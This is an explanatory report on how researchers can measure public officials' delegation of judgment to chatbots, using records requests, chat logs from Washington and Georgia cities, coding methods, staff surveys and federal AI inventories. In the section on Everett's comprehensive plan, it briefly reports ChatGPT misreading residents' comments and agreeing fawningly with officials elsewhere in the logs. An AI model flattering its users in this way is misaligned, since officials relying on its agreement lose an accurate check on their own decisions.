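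Democracy Forward has sued HUD and other agencies over AI records at least twice. Its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2025) names HUD and three other agencies. In January 2026, the government filed OPM's *Answer* (2026) for the Office of Personnel Management and the other defendants, denying the allegations. Democracy Forward's *FOIA Lawsuit* describes a separate case against HUD and the State Department. Neither case appears to have produced a ruling on whether prompts are exempt.

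Colorado Springs refused to give its mayor's chats to a local television station. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition reports that the city cited the state's exemptions for deliberative material and for "work product assembled for the benefit of elected officials". No court ruling on that refusal is known. But Colorado courts don't accept every such claim. In *City of Aurora v. The Sentinel Colorado* (2024), Aurora cited deliberation to withhold a recording of a meeting it had held without public notice, and the court denied its application to keep the recording secret.

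Other bodies have released their chats. In 2025, the Texas Department of Transportation gave a requester many of its employees' ChatGPT conversations. Harper notes that federal agencies can release deliberative material even when the exemption covers it, so a refusal partly reflects an agency's choice.

### Is a chatbot a colleague?

The case for protecting drafts is that people think better when they can be wrong in private. According to *"Preliminary" by Policy?*, officials who expect publication may keep contrary opinions to themselves, and a discarded idea may not reflect what the agency did. Both points also apply to officials' conversations with chatbots. An official who asks ChatGPT for the best arguments for closing a library may only be testing the idea, but a journalist could easily present the closure as a plan.

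An obvious objection is that secrecy can't make a chatbot's advice any franker, because a chatbot, unlike a colleague, has no career to protect. Wood similarly argued in Kentucky that a prompt is a conversation with an outside entity, not a frank discussion among employees. The attorney general's office answered that ChatGPT is software, so no outsider took part.

But if ChatGPT is only software, an employee's exchange with it isn't a discussion among employees that could be protected. Kentucky can avoid this problem because its law exempts notes as well as discussions, but avoiding it may be harder under FOIA. HUD's *FOIA Appeal Determination 22 A HQ 00054* (2022), which concerned a strategic plan, acknowledges that the exemption covers only "inter-agency or intra-agency memorandums or letters". A prompt typed into a company's chatbot doesn't clearly fit that description.

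HUD took that test from *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001). In that case, the Supreme Court ordered the release of papers that Native American tribes had sent to the department while seeking water for themselves. Courts have been more willing to let agencies withhold papers written by outside consultants who have no stake in the decision. HUD could compare a chatbot to such a consultant, or call the whole chat an internal draft, which courts often protect. A requester could answer that the consultant cases still involved people, who might be less candid if their advice could be released. It's hard to predict which side would win.

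The argument that disclosure would make officials less candid is stronger for prompts than for replies, because only the prompts contain an official's thoughts. Releasing only the replies could still reveal some of those thoughts, since a chatbot often restates the question in its answer. Harper objects more broadly that if prompts are exempt, officials could hide how they made any policy that involved AI, which may soon be nearly every policy.

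Some laws protect deliberative records only temporarily. Washington State's deliberative exemption ends once the agency has acted on the advice, whereas Kentucky's exemption for drafts and notes has no such limit. Even if officials in Seattle and Louisville asked for the same policy advice, records requests could reveal more of it in Seattle.

### Refusals on cost

The UK science department (DSIT) refused wider requests for the chats of all its staff and of all UK ministers, but these refusals don't show that the chats themselves were the obstacle. The requests also asked for policies, email discussions and briefings about AI use, the dates and times of chats, and the names and positions of the people involved, and one refusal covered all of this.

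The published summaries also cause problems for anyone building a dataset. DSIT's page on the staff request gives the outcome as "Request refused" without stating the ground, so a researcher who used only the summaries couldn't tell whether the reason was cost or secrecy. DSIT's *FOI2025-00262* (2025), the page on the ministers' request, dates the reply to 10 May 2025, but DSIT published the page on 10 April. The reply took either nine days or 39, depending on which date is right. Neither refusal appears to have led to a ruling by the ICO or a tribunal.

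A refusal on cost grounds removes heavy users of AI from the evidence, whether they used it for spelling or for sentencing policy. It is easier to get around than a claim of secrecy because a narrower request may succeed, as it did for Peter Kyle's prompts. A narrower request would not have helped Wood, because Louisville's argument applied to every chat. Some places also require officials to prove that a request is too burdensome. The University of Kentucky lost on that point in 2026 because it couldn't show that producing two emails would be unreasonable.

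### How withholding changes the count

Suppose a city's staff have 1,000 threads, and 200 of them (20%) delegate judgment. The city withholds 40% of the judgment threads, mostly as deliberative, and 5% of the rest, mostly for privacy. That removes 80 judgment threads and 40 others. A researcher receives the remaining 880 threads, of which 120 delegate judgment, and calculates a share of 13.6%.

In general, let *s* be the true share of judgment threads, *j* the proportion of those that the city withholds, and *k* the proportion of the other threads that it withholds. Then

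released share = *s*(1 − *j*) / [*s*(1 − *j*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *k*)].

The error depends on the difference between *j* and *k*, so even heavy withholding leaves the share unchanged if it removes the same proportion of both kinds of thread. Each row below starts from the same 1,000 threads.

| Judgment threads withheld | Other threads withheld | Share of released threads that delegate judgment |
|---|---|---|
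| 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 20% | 5% | 17.4% |
| 40% | 5% | 13.6% |
| 80% | 5% | 5% |
| 5% | 40% | 28.4% |

A city could produce the result in the last row by applying an exemption for preliminary drafts literally. Officials might withhold every letter and press release that ChatGPT drafted, yet release a short exchange in which a manager asked which bidder to choose. Privacy exemptions could have a similar effect, because many routine chats contain a resident's email. Security exemptions would mostly remove chats about computer code, which are also routine.

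Still, the middle rows seem more likely, because an official deciding what to withhold can usually argue more easily that a request for advice was deliberative than that a request to shorten an Instagram post was. But the percentages in the table are invented, and nobody seems to have published real ones for chat logs.

Uneven withholding can also create a false trend. Suppose the city released everything in 2025, then rewrote its AI policy along the lines *"Preliminary" by Policy?* recommends and began to withhold 40% of judgment threads and 5% of the others. The share of judgment threads in its released logs would fall from 20% to 13.6%. A researcher might conclude that officials had become a third less willing to let AI decide things, even though only the policy had changed.

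### Blacked-out passages

A redacted thread is usually better evidence than a missing one, because it at least shows that someone used a chatbot. How much more it shows depends on which parts are redacted.

| What is hidden | Problem for classifying the thread | Problem for linking it to other records |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The official may have dictated the decision or asked for one | The reply can still match a finished document |
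| The reply | The request is clear, but the AI's answer is not | No text to compare with the finished document |
| The person | Usually none, unless their role matters | No way to group one person's threads or find their later decisions |

Losing the prompt does the most damage to a study of delegation, because the reply might look the same whether an official delegated the drafting or the judgment. In the case of the street-food officer from the first section, a released reply reads like a complete refusal letter, with reasons. If the hidden prompt contained those reasons, the officer delegated drafting. If it contained only the application and the question "Should I approve this?", the officer asked ChatGPT to judge the case.

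If only the reply is hidden, a researcher can still see that the officer asked for a recommendation, but not whether the officer followed it. The researcher also can't check whether text from the reply appears in a government document. Sanford could trace the Bellingham mayor's grant letter to ChatGPT because the assistant's log contained the reply. With the reply blacked out, the log would show only that the assistant had asked for a letter.

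Privacy redactions often do less harm to the evidence. In the thread about the elderly Bellingham man's utility bills, the city could have hidden his entire email without obscuring what the official delegated. But in a thread about whether to dismiss an employee, nearly every sentence could be personal enough to redact.

Redacting officials' names prevents researchers from telling whether 100 threads came from 100 people or from one. They then can't calculate the share of staff who use AI, or adjust the margin of error for similar threads from the same person. Replacing each name with a consistent code would solve most of this, but it wouldn't help anyone trace a thread to its author's later decisions.

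Suppose officials black out the prompts in 100 of the 880 threads in the worked case. They redact sensitive threads more often, so 40 of the 100 come from the 120 threads that delegate judgment and 60 from the other 760. The researchers can't classify the redacted threads. Dropping them gives 80 judgment threads out of 780, or 10.3%, and treating them as routine gives 80 out of 880, or 9.1%. The true share is still 20%, so withholding and redaction together have roughly halved the estimate.

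### What a withholding log can recover

Sometimes a public body has to list the records it withheld. In US federal lawsuits this list is called a Vaughn index, after a 1973 case, and it describes each record without revealing its contents.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the group Protect Democracy requested documents on the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing AI models before release. The group filed the request in August 2026 and received an index at the end of October, after suing. The government withheld all 30 records, totalling 60 pages, but the index lists a seven-page Word document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026, and a seven-page draft executive order from May. It also gives the exemptions claimed for the framework. These were policy papers, not chats,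 but a similar index of chats could give each thread's date, length and exemption.

State procedures can produce something similar without a lawsuit. A metro government in Kentucky at first explained its email redactions only by calling them "preliminary" or an "attorney-client communication". The Kentucky Attorney General's *25-ORD-378* (2025) found that this broke the law. On appeal, the government explained who took part in each email chain, what they discussed in general terms, and why the exemption applied. In a Pennsylvania appeal over emails, the governor's office supplied two logs of withheld records and a directory of the senders and recipients, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Open Records. In both cases the details came only after an appeal, so a study that stops at the first refusal will miss them.

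Even a bare count of withheld records lets a researcher put bounds on the true share. In the worked case, suppose all the released prompts are legible and the city discloses that it withheld 120 threads. If none of the withheld threads involved delegated judgment, the true share is 120 out of 1,000, or 12%. If all of them did, it is 240 out of 1,000, or 24%. These bounds contain the true share of 20% and require no assumption about why the city withheld the threads. If the prompts in 100 of the released threads are also blacked out, the bounds widen to 8% and 30%.

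Page counts are less useful, because a researcher has to guess how many threads they represent. Suppose the city says only that it withheld 600 pages, and the released threads average three pages. The researcher would estimate that 200 threads are missing and calculate bounds of 11% and 30%. But requests for advice may run longer than requests to fix a sentence. If the withheld threads average five pages, only 120 are missing, and the bounds should have been 12% and 24%.

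The rulings in Kentucky and Pennsylvania show that officials used exemptions for notes and deliberation to cover ordinary drafting as well, so a count of delegated judgments shouldn't include every thread withheld as deliberative. A subject line such as "comparison of shortlisted bidders" would be much better evidence than the name of the exemption. Standard legal wording doesn't help either. HUD (2026), in its annual report on FOIA, says that its reply letters confirm that it considered whether release would cause harm, but researchers can't use that sentence to distinguish one withheld chat from another because it appears in every letter.

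Labels on withheld material can at least show that a body uses AI. HUD withheld "AI prompts", so someone there had almost certainly written some, and a study of the share of agencies that use AI should count HUD as a user even though it released no prompts. Louisville should count too, because it told the attorney general's office that its employees use ChatGPT to brainstorm and prepare drafts. Some refusals don't show whether a body uses AI. FOIA allows agencies in some circumstances to neither confirm nor deny that records exist, and a UK body that refuses on cost may never have searched for them.

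Louisville's refusal provides no evidence about the share of threads that delegate judgment. The ruling that upheld it gives no number of chats, pages or users, so the share in the mayor's office could be anything from 0% to 100%.

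## How can a chat log show that judgment was delegated, and not only drafting?

A chat log ends when the official copies the reply, so it can't show on its own whether the official delegated judgment. A researcher also has to check the finished document and whether anyone reconsidered the chatbot's choices. The clearest published example comes from Kingsland, where ChatGPT set water fees that the city approved and its water superintendent later questioned.

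### From a log to a finding

The work takes five steps.

1. Classify the request on the scale of delegation, according to what the official had already decided and what the prompt left open.
2. Find the finished document. The date and subject of a thread usually narrow the search to a few emails, council agendas or entries in the city code.
3. Compare the chatbot's text with the finished one, and with anything the official pasted in.
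4. Trace the edits and approvals, using saved drafts, covering emails and minutes.
5. Look for independent review, meaning that someone other than the person who wrote the prompt knew enough to object and had the chance to.

Many threads that ask for a judgment will not show that an official delegated it. Suppose 100 threads ask for a judgment, and a researcher can link 60 of them to a later document or decision. In 30 of those 60, the official followed the chatbot's answer, and 20 of those 30 show no sign of review. The number of judgments adopted without review then lies between 20 and 60, because any number of the 40 unlinked threads could have led to an unreviewed action that left no document, such as a phone call.

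The first step is hard because prompts that ask for similar texts can leave very different decisions to ChatGPT. A Bellingham employee asked for a reply to a journalist's question about union organising and told ChatGPT to say "We respect the process" and "support our staff". An Everett employee asked what the mayor "should say about the value of" a new criminal justice training centre. Both prompts would produce a short public statement, but the Bellingham employee had already chosen the message, while the Everett employee left ChatGPT to work out why the centre was valuable.

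| Request | What the official had settled | What the prompt left open |
|---|---|---|
| Reply about union organising | The message and the tone | The wording |
| Talking points on the training centre | That the mayor would praise it | The reasons |
| Rewrite another county's data centre rules | That the city needed rules, and the model for them | How to adapt the model |
| Summarise public comments | Which comments to include | What residents want |

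### Comparing the Washington logs with the finished texts

Sanford compared several Washington logs with the finished texts, and the matches range from complete to barely recognisable.

About half the sentences in the Bellingham mayor's letter supporting the Lummi Nation's grant application matched ChatGPT's, but that figure doesn't show how much of ChatGPT's draft officials kept. If ChatGPT had written 40 sentences and officials had used 10 of them in a 20-sentence letter, half the letter would match even though officials had discarded three quarters of the draft.

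It also matters which half matched. Somebody in the mayor's office had presumably decided to support the application, so a matching sentence of praise for the tribe shows only drafting. A matching statistic is evidence of delegated judgment, because the mayor's assistant had asked ChatGPT for "some facts about violence in native communities" and let it choose them. The mayor, Kim Lund, says she reads such texts from top to bottom and imagines that "a word or two" gets changed. Someone changed far more than that here, but the published comparison doesn't establish whether it was Lund or the assistant.

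A letter about police drones from Everett's mayor, Cassie Franklin, matched ChatGPT's text completely, and she couldn't remember being told that ChatGPT had written it. Her administration had the idea of asking Congressman Rick Larsen to co-sponsor a bill. But its three-sentence prompt had room for few arguments, so ChatGPT probably chose some of those in the letter. The administration delegated mostly drafting, but also some judgment about why the bill deserved support.

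Another Everett employee had ChatGPT write a speech for Mayor Franklin to give at a meeting of Sound Transit, the regional transport agency. The speech in the video only vaguely resembles the draft. A count of chat threads would still record it as an AI-written speech, although the audience heard little of the draft. Staff may have rewritten the text, or Franklin may have improvised. Only the speaking notes, if they survive, could show which happened.

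Sometimes the review happens inside the chat. An Everett employee asked ChatGPT to identify the main themes in residents' comments on the city's draft comprehensive plan. ChatGPT put 29 comments in a "high growth" category and reported "significant concerns" about the pace of development. The employee looked over the 29 comments, found that their tone favoured more housing, and told ChatGPT so. ChatGPT replied with thanks and a promise of a new analysis.

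Without the employee's objection, the city might have believed that its residents opposed growth when they supported it. The employee delegated a judgment about public opinion and then took it back. A researcher would have to read the 29 comments to check whether the employee was right, because ChatGPT, which quickly agreed, also agreed fawningly with officials elsewhere in the logs.

The objection is on record only because the employee typed it into the chat. Someone who noticed the same mistake and corrected it in a word processor would leave a log that looks like blind acceptance. Logs alone will therefore make officials seem less careful than they are.

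Officials used a lot of ChatGPT's text in another part of the comprehensive plan, but they also checked it closely. ChatGPT repeatedly got percentages wrong while analysing which racial groups struggled most with housing costs, and an employee criticised it for making unsubstantiated claims. The city council later approved updates containing large paragraphs of ChatGPT's writing and analysis. Sanford found no apparent factual errors in the published version, and Franklin pointed out that many people oversee the plan. The checking is good evidence that officials kept control of the facts, but it doesn't show whether anyone also questioned which disparities the analysis emphasised.

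### The data centre ordinance

Lee Spell based Kingsland's ordinance on DeKalb County's proposed rules, so a researcher would need to compare the ordinance with both those rules and ChatGPT's output. Without DeKalb's text, the researcher would credit ChatGPT with choices that DeKalb's officials had made. A provision that appears in all three texts came from DeKalb. One that appears only in ChatGPT's output and the ordinance came from ChatGPT, unless Spell asked for it in a prompt. One that appears only in the ordinance came from someone who edited the draft afterwards.

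The ordinance contains many choices to trace. It required large data centres to be 500 feet from residential zones, or 300 feet in some cases, and to use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water, according to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026). It also let the city manager waive the cooling requirement and allowed large data centres in "heavy industrial" zones, which Kingsland's code does not have, as Raw Story reported in *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026).

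The missing zone is the most useful of these details because anyone who had checked the draft against Kingsland's own zoning code should have caught the error, whether it came from DeKalb or from ChatGPT. The waiver is harder to interpret because it gave more power to Spell, who was writing the prompts. He may have wanted it, or he may have accepted it without much thought. Guillaud (2026), in *Vers des municipalités pilotées à l’IA ?*, a French account of Transformer's investigation, reports that Spell adopted ChatGPT's suggestions for the ordinance within minutes and added nothing of his own.

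The council approved the ordinance 3–0, but the vote is weak evidence of independent review because nobody had told the members that ChatGPT wrote the ordinance. Commissioners in Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, were better informed. Before a meeting, they argued about agenda items that one commissioner said were drafted partly or wholly with AI, according to WSB-TV's *Use of AI in legislation puts county commission at odds* (2026).

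Kingsland did not really review its ordinance until a developer proposed an industrial park that could include data centres. City staff then concluded that "more work needs to be done", including on how the ordinance fitted the zoning rules, and the city proposed suspending it for 90 days. The council later rescinded it (Downing, 2026, *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*).

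The ordinance ran into trouble in large part because the city had held no public hearing. Spell called this an "unintentional procedural oversight" but maintained that a hearing may not have been necessary. Officials could also fail to hold a hearing for an ordinance they wrote entirely themselves, so this doesn't show that delegation to ChatGPT caused the ordinance to fail.

### The anti-discrimination policy and the water fees

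*City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the prompt for Kingsland's anti-discrimination policy was little more than an instruction to ChatGPT to write a Title VI policy for the city. Title VI is the part of the US Civil Rights Act that bars discrimination in federally funded programmes.

Kingsland changed only the contact details before adopting the result, so judging by the text alone, the delegation was almost complete. But federal law determines much of what such a policy must contain, and many cities have similar ones, so most of the drafting required little judgment. The passages to examine are those where the city still had choices, such as who handles complaints and how long people have to make them.

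Spell left ChatGPT far more to decide in October 2025, with a request for rules on backflow, in which water runs the wrong way through the pipes. ChatGPT produced a first draft and offered to turn it into a full ordinance. Forty seconds later Spell replied "yes". ChatGPT then offered a resolution setting fees, inspection schedules and deadlines, followed by a guide for staff and customers. Spell said yes to both. The session lasted about three minutes, and two weeks later the city approved the package almost unchanged.

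The package included a $25 annual registration fee, which is much stronger evidence of delegated judgment than the anti-discrimination policy. Spell's replies didn't specify how much to charge or how often. ChatGPT supplied both, and the city adopted them. Kingsland's water superintendent, the official who knew most about the subject, later told Transformer that the fee should have been a one-time charge. Downing adds that the superintendent didn't recognise another of the fees.

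Many requests fall between these two. In March 2025 Spell asked ChatGPT for an ordinance on tiny houses that would limit the effect on existing neighbourhoods, give the tiny-house district its own planning rules and keep it looking tidy. ChatGPT filled in the rules, many of which a planner from another county found vague. One set a minimum distance from other homes without making clear whether to measure to the nearest house or to the edge of its land, according to Guillaud. Spell chose the aims but delegated the details, which may still decide who can build.

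### "Every ordinance gets human review"

Spell says that he and his staff review every ordinance, and that if a ChatGPT draft needs no editing, the city uses it as written. Both statements could be true, but unchanged text can't show whether anyone reviewed it, because a careful reviewer would also leave a good draft alone.

The length of a session measures how long ChatGPT took to write the text and Spell took to reply, not how long anyone spent reading it later. The city had two weeks to read the backflow package and 76 days to read the data centre ordinance. The AI Governance Institute nevertheless treats the short sessions as evidence that oversight failed.

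Mistakes that survive review are better evidence. Suppose a careful review would catch a reference to a non-existent zone 80% of the time and a cursory one 10% of the time. The mistake would then survive 20% of careful reviews and 90% of cursory ones, so it would be 4.5 times as likely to survive a cursory review. A researcher who thought the two kinds of review equally likely before finding the mistake should then put the chance of a cursory one at about 82%.

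That calculation is fair only if the researcher picked the ordinance at random. Reporters look for ordinances with mistakes, and across dozens of ordinances even careful reviewers will miss a few.

Interviews can also help. When Transformer's reporter, Steven Hsieh, asked what some terms in another Kingsland resolution referred to, Spell answered that one would have to ask GPT where they came from. An official who can't explain a rule probably didn't choose it, but plenty of officials would also struggle to explain clauses they copied from a neighbouring city ten years ago. Interviewers should therefore ask the same question of people who wrote ordinances without AI.

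### Why matching text can mislead

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance that ChatGPT had written. Councilman Ramiro Rosário submitted it unchanged and didn't tell colleagues where it came from, according to *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* (Jeantet and Savarese, 2023). But he had already set the policy in his prompt, which the South China Morning Post printed, by asking for a law to stop the water department from charging property owners for a new meter when someone steals the old one. Rosário therefore made the main decision himself and delegated the drafting. He delegated judgment only if the law also contained rules that the prompt hadn't mentioned.

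Boilerplate also makes delegation look greater than it was. Official documents repeat the same definitions, legal references and closing clauses, and ChatGPT reproduces them because it learned from similar documents. A researcher can correct for this by comparing the text with similar documents from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Suppose a policy has 50 sentences and 45 match the chatbot's output, but 35 of those 45 also appear in older policies from other cities. Only 10 sentences, or 20% of the policy, match the chatbot's output but not the older policies. *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (Skianis, 2025) assembled Greek government decisions in machine-readable form and looked for boilerplate in them. A similar collection of American ordinances would make this comparison much easier.

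ChatGPT's reply can also repeat the official's own words. If an official pastes in an email and asks for a friendlier tone, much of the final email will match ChatGPT's output, but nearly all of the matching text will also be in the original.

Text matching can also miss delegation. An official might ask a chatbot whether to close a library, follow its advice, and write the announcement alone. None of the chatbot's words would appear in the announcement, even though the official had left the most important decision to it. An official who follows advice to do nothing may write no document to compare with the chat log.

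Software that compares meanings instead of words would catch more paraphrases, but it could miss small changes with large effects. It might rate "a $25 annual fee" and "a $25 one-time fee" as nearly identical, even though they differ on the point that Kingsland's superintendent raised. *OpenGovCorpus*, which tests chatbots on questions from the public about UK government services, found that similarity scores alone missed answers that didn't fit the person's situation.

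Everett's communications manager, Simone Tarver, distinguishes "AI-generated" text, which a chatbot produces "out of thin air", from "AI-assisted" text, which starts from existing documents or which people change substantially. This distinction may be sensible for labelling, but it doesn't show how much judgment was delegated. Kingsland's anti-discrimination policy would count as generated, and its data centre ordinance would count as assisted because Spell supplied DeKalb's rules, even though the ordinance involved many more open choices.

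### Coding thousands of threads

*GovChat* is too large for anyone to trace every thread by hand, so its researchers sorted threads into categories (coding). Their abstract doesn't define "value-laden judgment" or explain how they coded it. They report that 19% of the legal citations the chatbots generated were wrong. An official who relies on a wrong citation has let the chatbot settle a point of law, but the 19% doesn't show how many officials did this.

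Coders could read "value-laden" narrowly or very broadly. When the Everett employee asked ChatGPT what policy questions a tenant protection law raised, one coder might see delegated judgment, because the choice of questions shapes the decision. Another might see research, because the employee asked for questions and not answers. A workable rule could be to count an exchange as delegated judgment if the reply settles a choice on which informed officials might reasonably disagree, and the prompt had not already settled it. By that rule, the tenant question would count only if the city treated ChatGPT's list as complete.

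To find out whether a rule works, two people should code the same threads separately. Simple agreement can look impressive when the category is rare. Suppose each coder marks 100 of 1,000 threads as delegated judgment, but they agree on only 50 of these. They also agree that 850 threads are not delegated judgment, so their overall agreement is 90%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

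κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here *p*ₑ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so κ = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. Perfect agreement would score 1, and many researchers would consider 0.44 too low to rely on. Both coders would still report that exactly 10% of threads delegate judgment, so matching totals are no guarantee that they mean the same thing.

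Language models can code thousands of threads quickly, but a small error rate matters a great deal when most threads are routine. Let *s* be the true share of judgment threads, *h* the proportion of those that the model correctly marks, and *f* the proportion of other threads that it marks by mistake. The share it reports is

*q* = *sh* + (1 − *s*)*f*.

If 5% of threads delegate judgment, and the model catches 80% of them but also marks 10% of the rest, it will report 13.5%. Most of the threads it marks will be routine ones. Researchers who know the error rates can recover the true share by rearranging the formula:

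*s* = (*q* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*).

To estimate the error rates, people have to code a random sample of the same threads. Even 900 routine threads would leave a margin of error of about two percentage points on *f*. If *f* were 8% instead of 10%, the corrected share would be 7.6%, and if it were 12%, the share would be 2.2%. The coders would also have to agree with each other, or there would be no settled answer to check the model against. A second language model would be a cheaper check, but it might make the same mistakes as the first.

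Coders of either kind need the whole thread, because a "yes" from Spell can't be interpreted without the ChatGPT offer that preceded it. From April 2025, according to Guillaud, ChatGPT ended more than half of its replies to Spell by proposing a specific next step, and Spell accepted some of these offers but not all. It would therefore help to record whether the official or the chatbot proposed each task. If delegation rises after a chatbot starts making more offers, the cause may be the change in the product rather than officials becoming more willing to delegate.

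### Threads, users, documents and decisions

The backflow session is one of Spell's 1,974 threads, or 0.05%. It had one user and produced three documents, which settled the amount and frequency of several fees, the timing of inspections and the deadlines. The session carries much more weight in a count of decisions than in a count of threads.

The choice of unit can reverse a comparison between two cities. Suppose each city makes 400 formal decisions a year and has 50 chatbot users, who produce 1,000 threads and 200 documents. In the first city, one manager does all the delegating of judgment, while in the second, 40 people each delegate one judgment.

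| Unit | First city | Second city |
|---|---|---|
| Threads that delegate judgment | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Users who ever do so | 1 of 50 (2%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Documents containing a delegated judgment | 30 of 200 (15%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Formal decisions that follow one | 10 of 400 (2.5%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |

The first city delegates more if we count threads or documents, and the second delegates more if we count users or decisions. The right measure depends on the purpose. Officials planning staff training need the share of users, while a resident worried about who makes the rules needs the share of decisions.

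Trends also depend on the unit of measurement. Spell went from a few sessions a week in 2024 to several on almost every weekday in spring 2025, and began to ask about more serious matters. If an official's judgment threads rose from one out of three threads a week to three out of twenty, their share would fall from 33% to 15% even though their number had tripled.

A single thread may also need more than one code. In the thread about the 29 comments, the user delegates a judgment in the first prompt and rejects the result in a later message. Researchers would count this thread as delegation if they coded only opening prompts, but not if they coded outcomes.

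Researchers who study chatbot conversations often remove duplicates before counting. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of political content in public chat collections, drops identical user texts so that copied prompts don't inflate the totals. This makes sense for measuring what people talk about, but it could remove the most important cases when measuring delegation. An official who pastes the same instruction into 200 chats to score 200 grant applications has delegated 200 judgments.

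## How do records compare with surveys, inventories, usage data and text detection?

Chat logs show in detail what officials ask a chatbot, but only for the people whose chats a public body releases. Surveys, official inventories, usage counts and AI text detectors cover many more officials but show much less about each one.

| Source | Does anyone use AI? | How often? | What for? | Did it affect a decision? |
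|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | Yes, if the body releases them | For the released accounts | In detail | Only after comparison with other records |
| Staff surveys | Yes, if staff answer accurately | Roughly, from memory | Broad types of task | Only in the staff's opinion |
| Inventories and registers | For tools that officials report | No | A short description of each tool | Sometimes, in the agency's opinion |
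| Usage counts | For accounts the body manages | Precisely | Rarely | No |
| Text detection | For the documents tested | Only as a share of the text | The finished text, not the request | No |

### Staff surveys

In the last quarter of 2025, 43% of US public-sector employees told the polling company Gallup that they used AI at work at least a few times a year. The figure was 28% in mid-2024 and 17% in mid-2023, as Makridis reports in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*. The public-sector share is probably higher now, because use among all US employees had reached 53% by August 2026, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

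Among public employees, 43% used AI at all, but only 21% used it daily or several times a week. The figures for private employees were 41% and 25%, so government is ahead of business on any use but behind on frequent use.

Neither threshold measures how much work goes through AI. Suppose a frequent user has 150 AI sessions a year and an occasional user has six. Among 100 public employees, the 21 frequent users would have 3,150 sessions and the 22 occasional users would have 132, or 4% of the total. Adding or losing a few occasional users would therefore change the headline figure but hardly affect the amount of delegation.

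Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling, and employees answer for themselves. The survey can therefore include staff from a city that refuses every records request, which avoids the worst problem with released logs. Gallup also weights the answers by age, education and other traits, but this wouldn't correct the results if AI users were more willing to fill in a web survey than non-users of the same age and education.

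Employees may also answer wrongly. Some may not realise that a button in their word processor uses AI, and others may not want to admit to breaking a policy. The formula for correcting a language model's coding errors can also correct for these wrong answers. If 90% of users and 5% of non-users say they use AI, a reported 43% means the true figure is about 45%. If those rates are 70% and 2%, the true figure is about 60%.

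Even an accurate survey answer can miss delegation by other people. A mayor who never uses a chatbot could truthfully answer "no" while signing AI-written letters every week.

In another survey, over 70% of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, including the US, said they used AI, according to ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026). Google, which sells AI to governments, sponsored the survey. Differences in the countries, samples or questions could explain much of the gap between 43% and 70%, so the two figures are not evidence of a trend.

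Surveys can also cover the tasks people use AI for. Writing, editing and research are the most common uses among US workers, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026). But "research" could mean looking up a rule or asking AI which policy to adopt, and a survey would need much more specific questions to distinguish them.

Gallup found that in public bodies that had adopted AI, 65% of employees with strong support from managers used it frequently, compared with 37% of those with little support. If supportive managers are also more willing to release chats, the available logs will come disproportionately from places where staff use AI frequently.

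### The US federal inventory

US law requires federal agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI "use cases", meaning the specific purposes for which they develop, buy or use AI. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The entries include projects still in development and some that agencies have abandoned.

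Government Executive put the growth since 2024 at 105%, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* put it at nearly 70%. The figures differ because Government Executive used a 2024 total of 1,757 entries, which late submissions and updates had raised to 2,133, as FedScoop had reported earlier.

Even 70% overstates the growth in use. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that the cause was more complete reporting, not a major change in use. Without NASA, the total rose from 2,115 to 3,186, or about 51%, and some of that increase may also come from better reporting.

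The inventory is particularly uninformative about drafting. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists 20 common uses of commercial AI, each of which an agency may report just once, however many of its offices use AI that way. One of the 20 is writing first drafts of documents and briefings. In its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), the US International Trade Commission answers "Y" for this use, names Microsoft 365 Copilot as the product, and estimates the number of licences or users at "1-100". That could mean one employee used Copilot to draft one memo, or 100 employees use it to draft everything.

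The inventory is more informative about judgment. Agencies must label a use "high-impact" if the AI's output is "the principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects, such as whether someone gets a government service. In 2025 they gave this label to 445 uses, about 12% of the total. The previous year's test was broader and covered AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched over 1,000 uses across the two years and found 32 that had lost their high-risk status. For more than half of these, the agency explained that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

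The new test could miss a lot of delegated judgment. If an official approves 200 of a system's recommendations in ten minutes, the agency can still claim that the official's review is the principal basis for each decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to determine whether AI was part of the decision-making process at all.

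The inventory leaves out some of the most consequential uses of AI. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and other agencies may omit national security systems. Brookings notes that the inventory also doesn't account for AI that DOGE deployed. HUD used DOGE's SweetREX tool to recommend rules for repeal, which is among the best-documented cases of delegated judgment in the federal government. If Brookings is right, this use is known from released records and not from the inventory.

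Auditors have found gaps in the civilian entries too. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 inventories. The Department of Agriculture's inspectors could not verify that its list of 82 operational uses was complete, because the department relied entirely on staff to report their own AI once a year (USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026)). The Small Business Administration published no inventory for 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026). A missing inventory, like a no-records reply, does not show that an agency has no AI.

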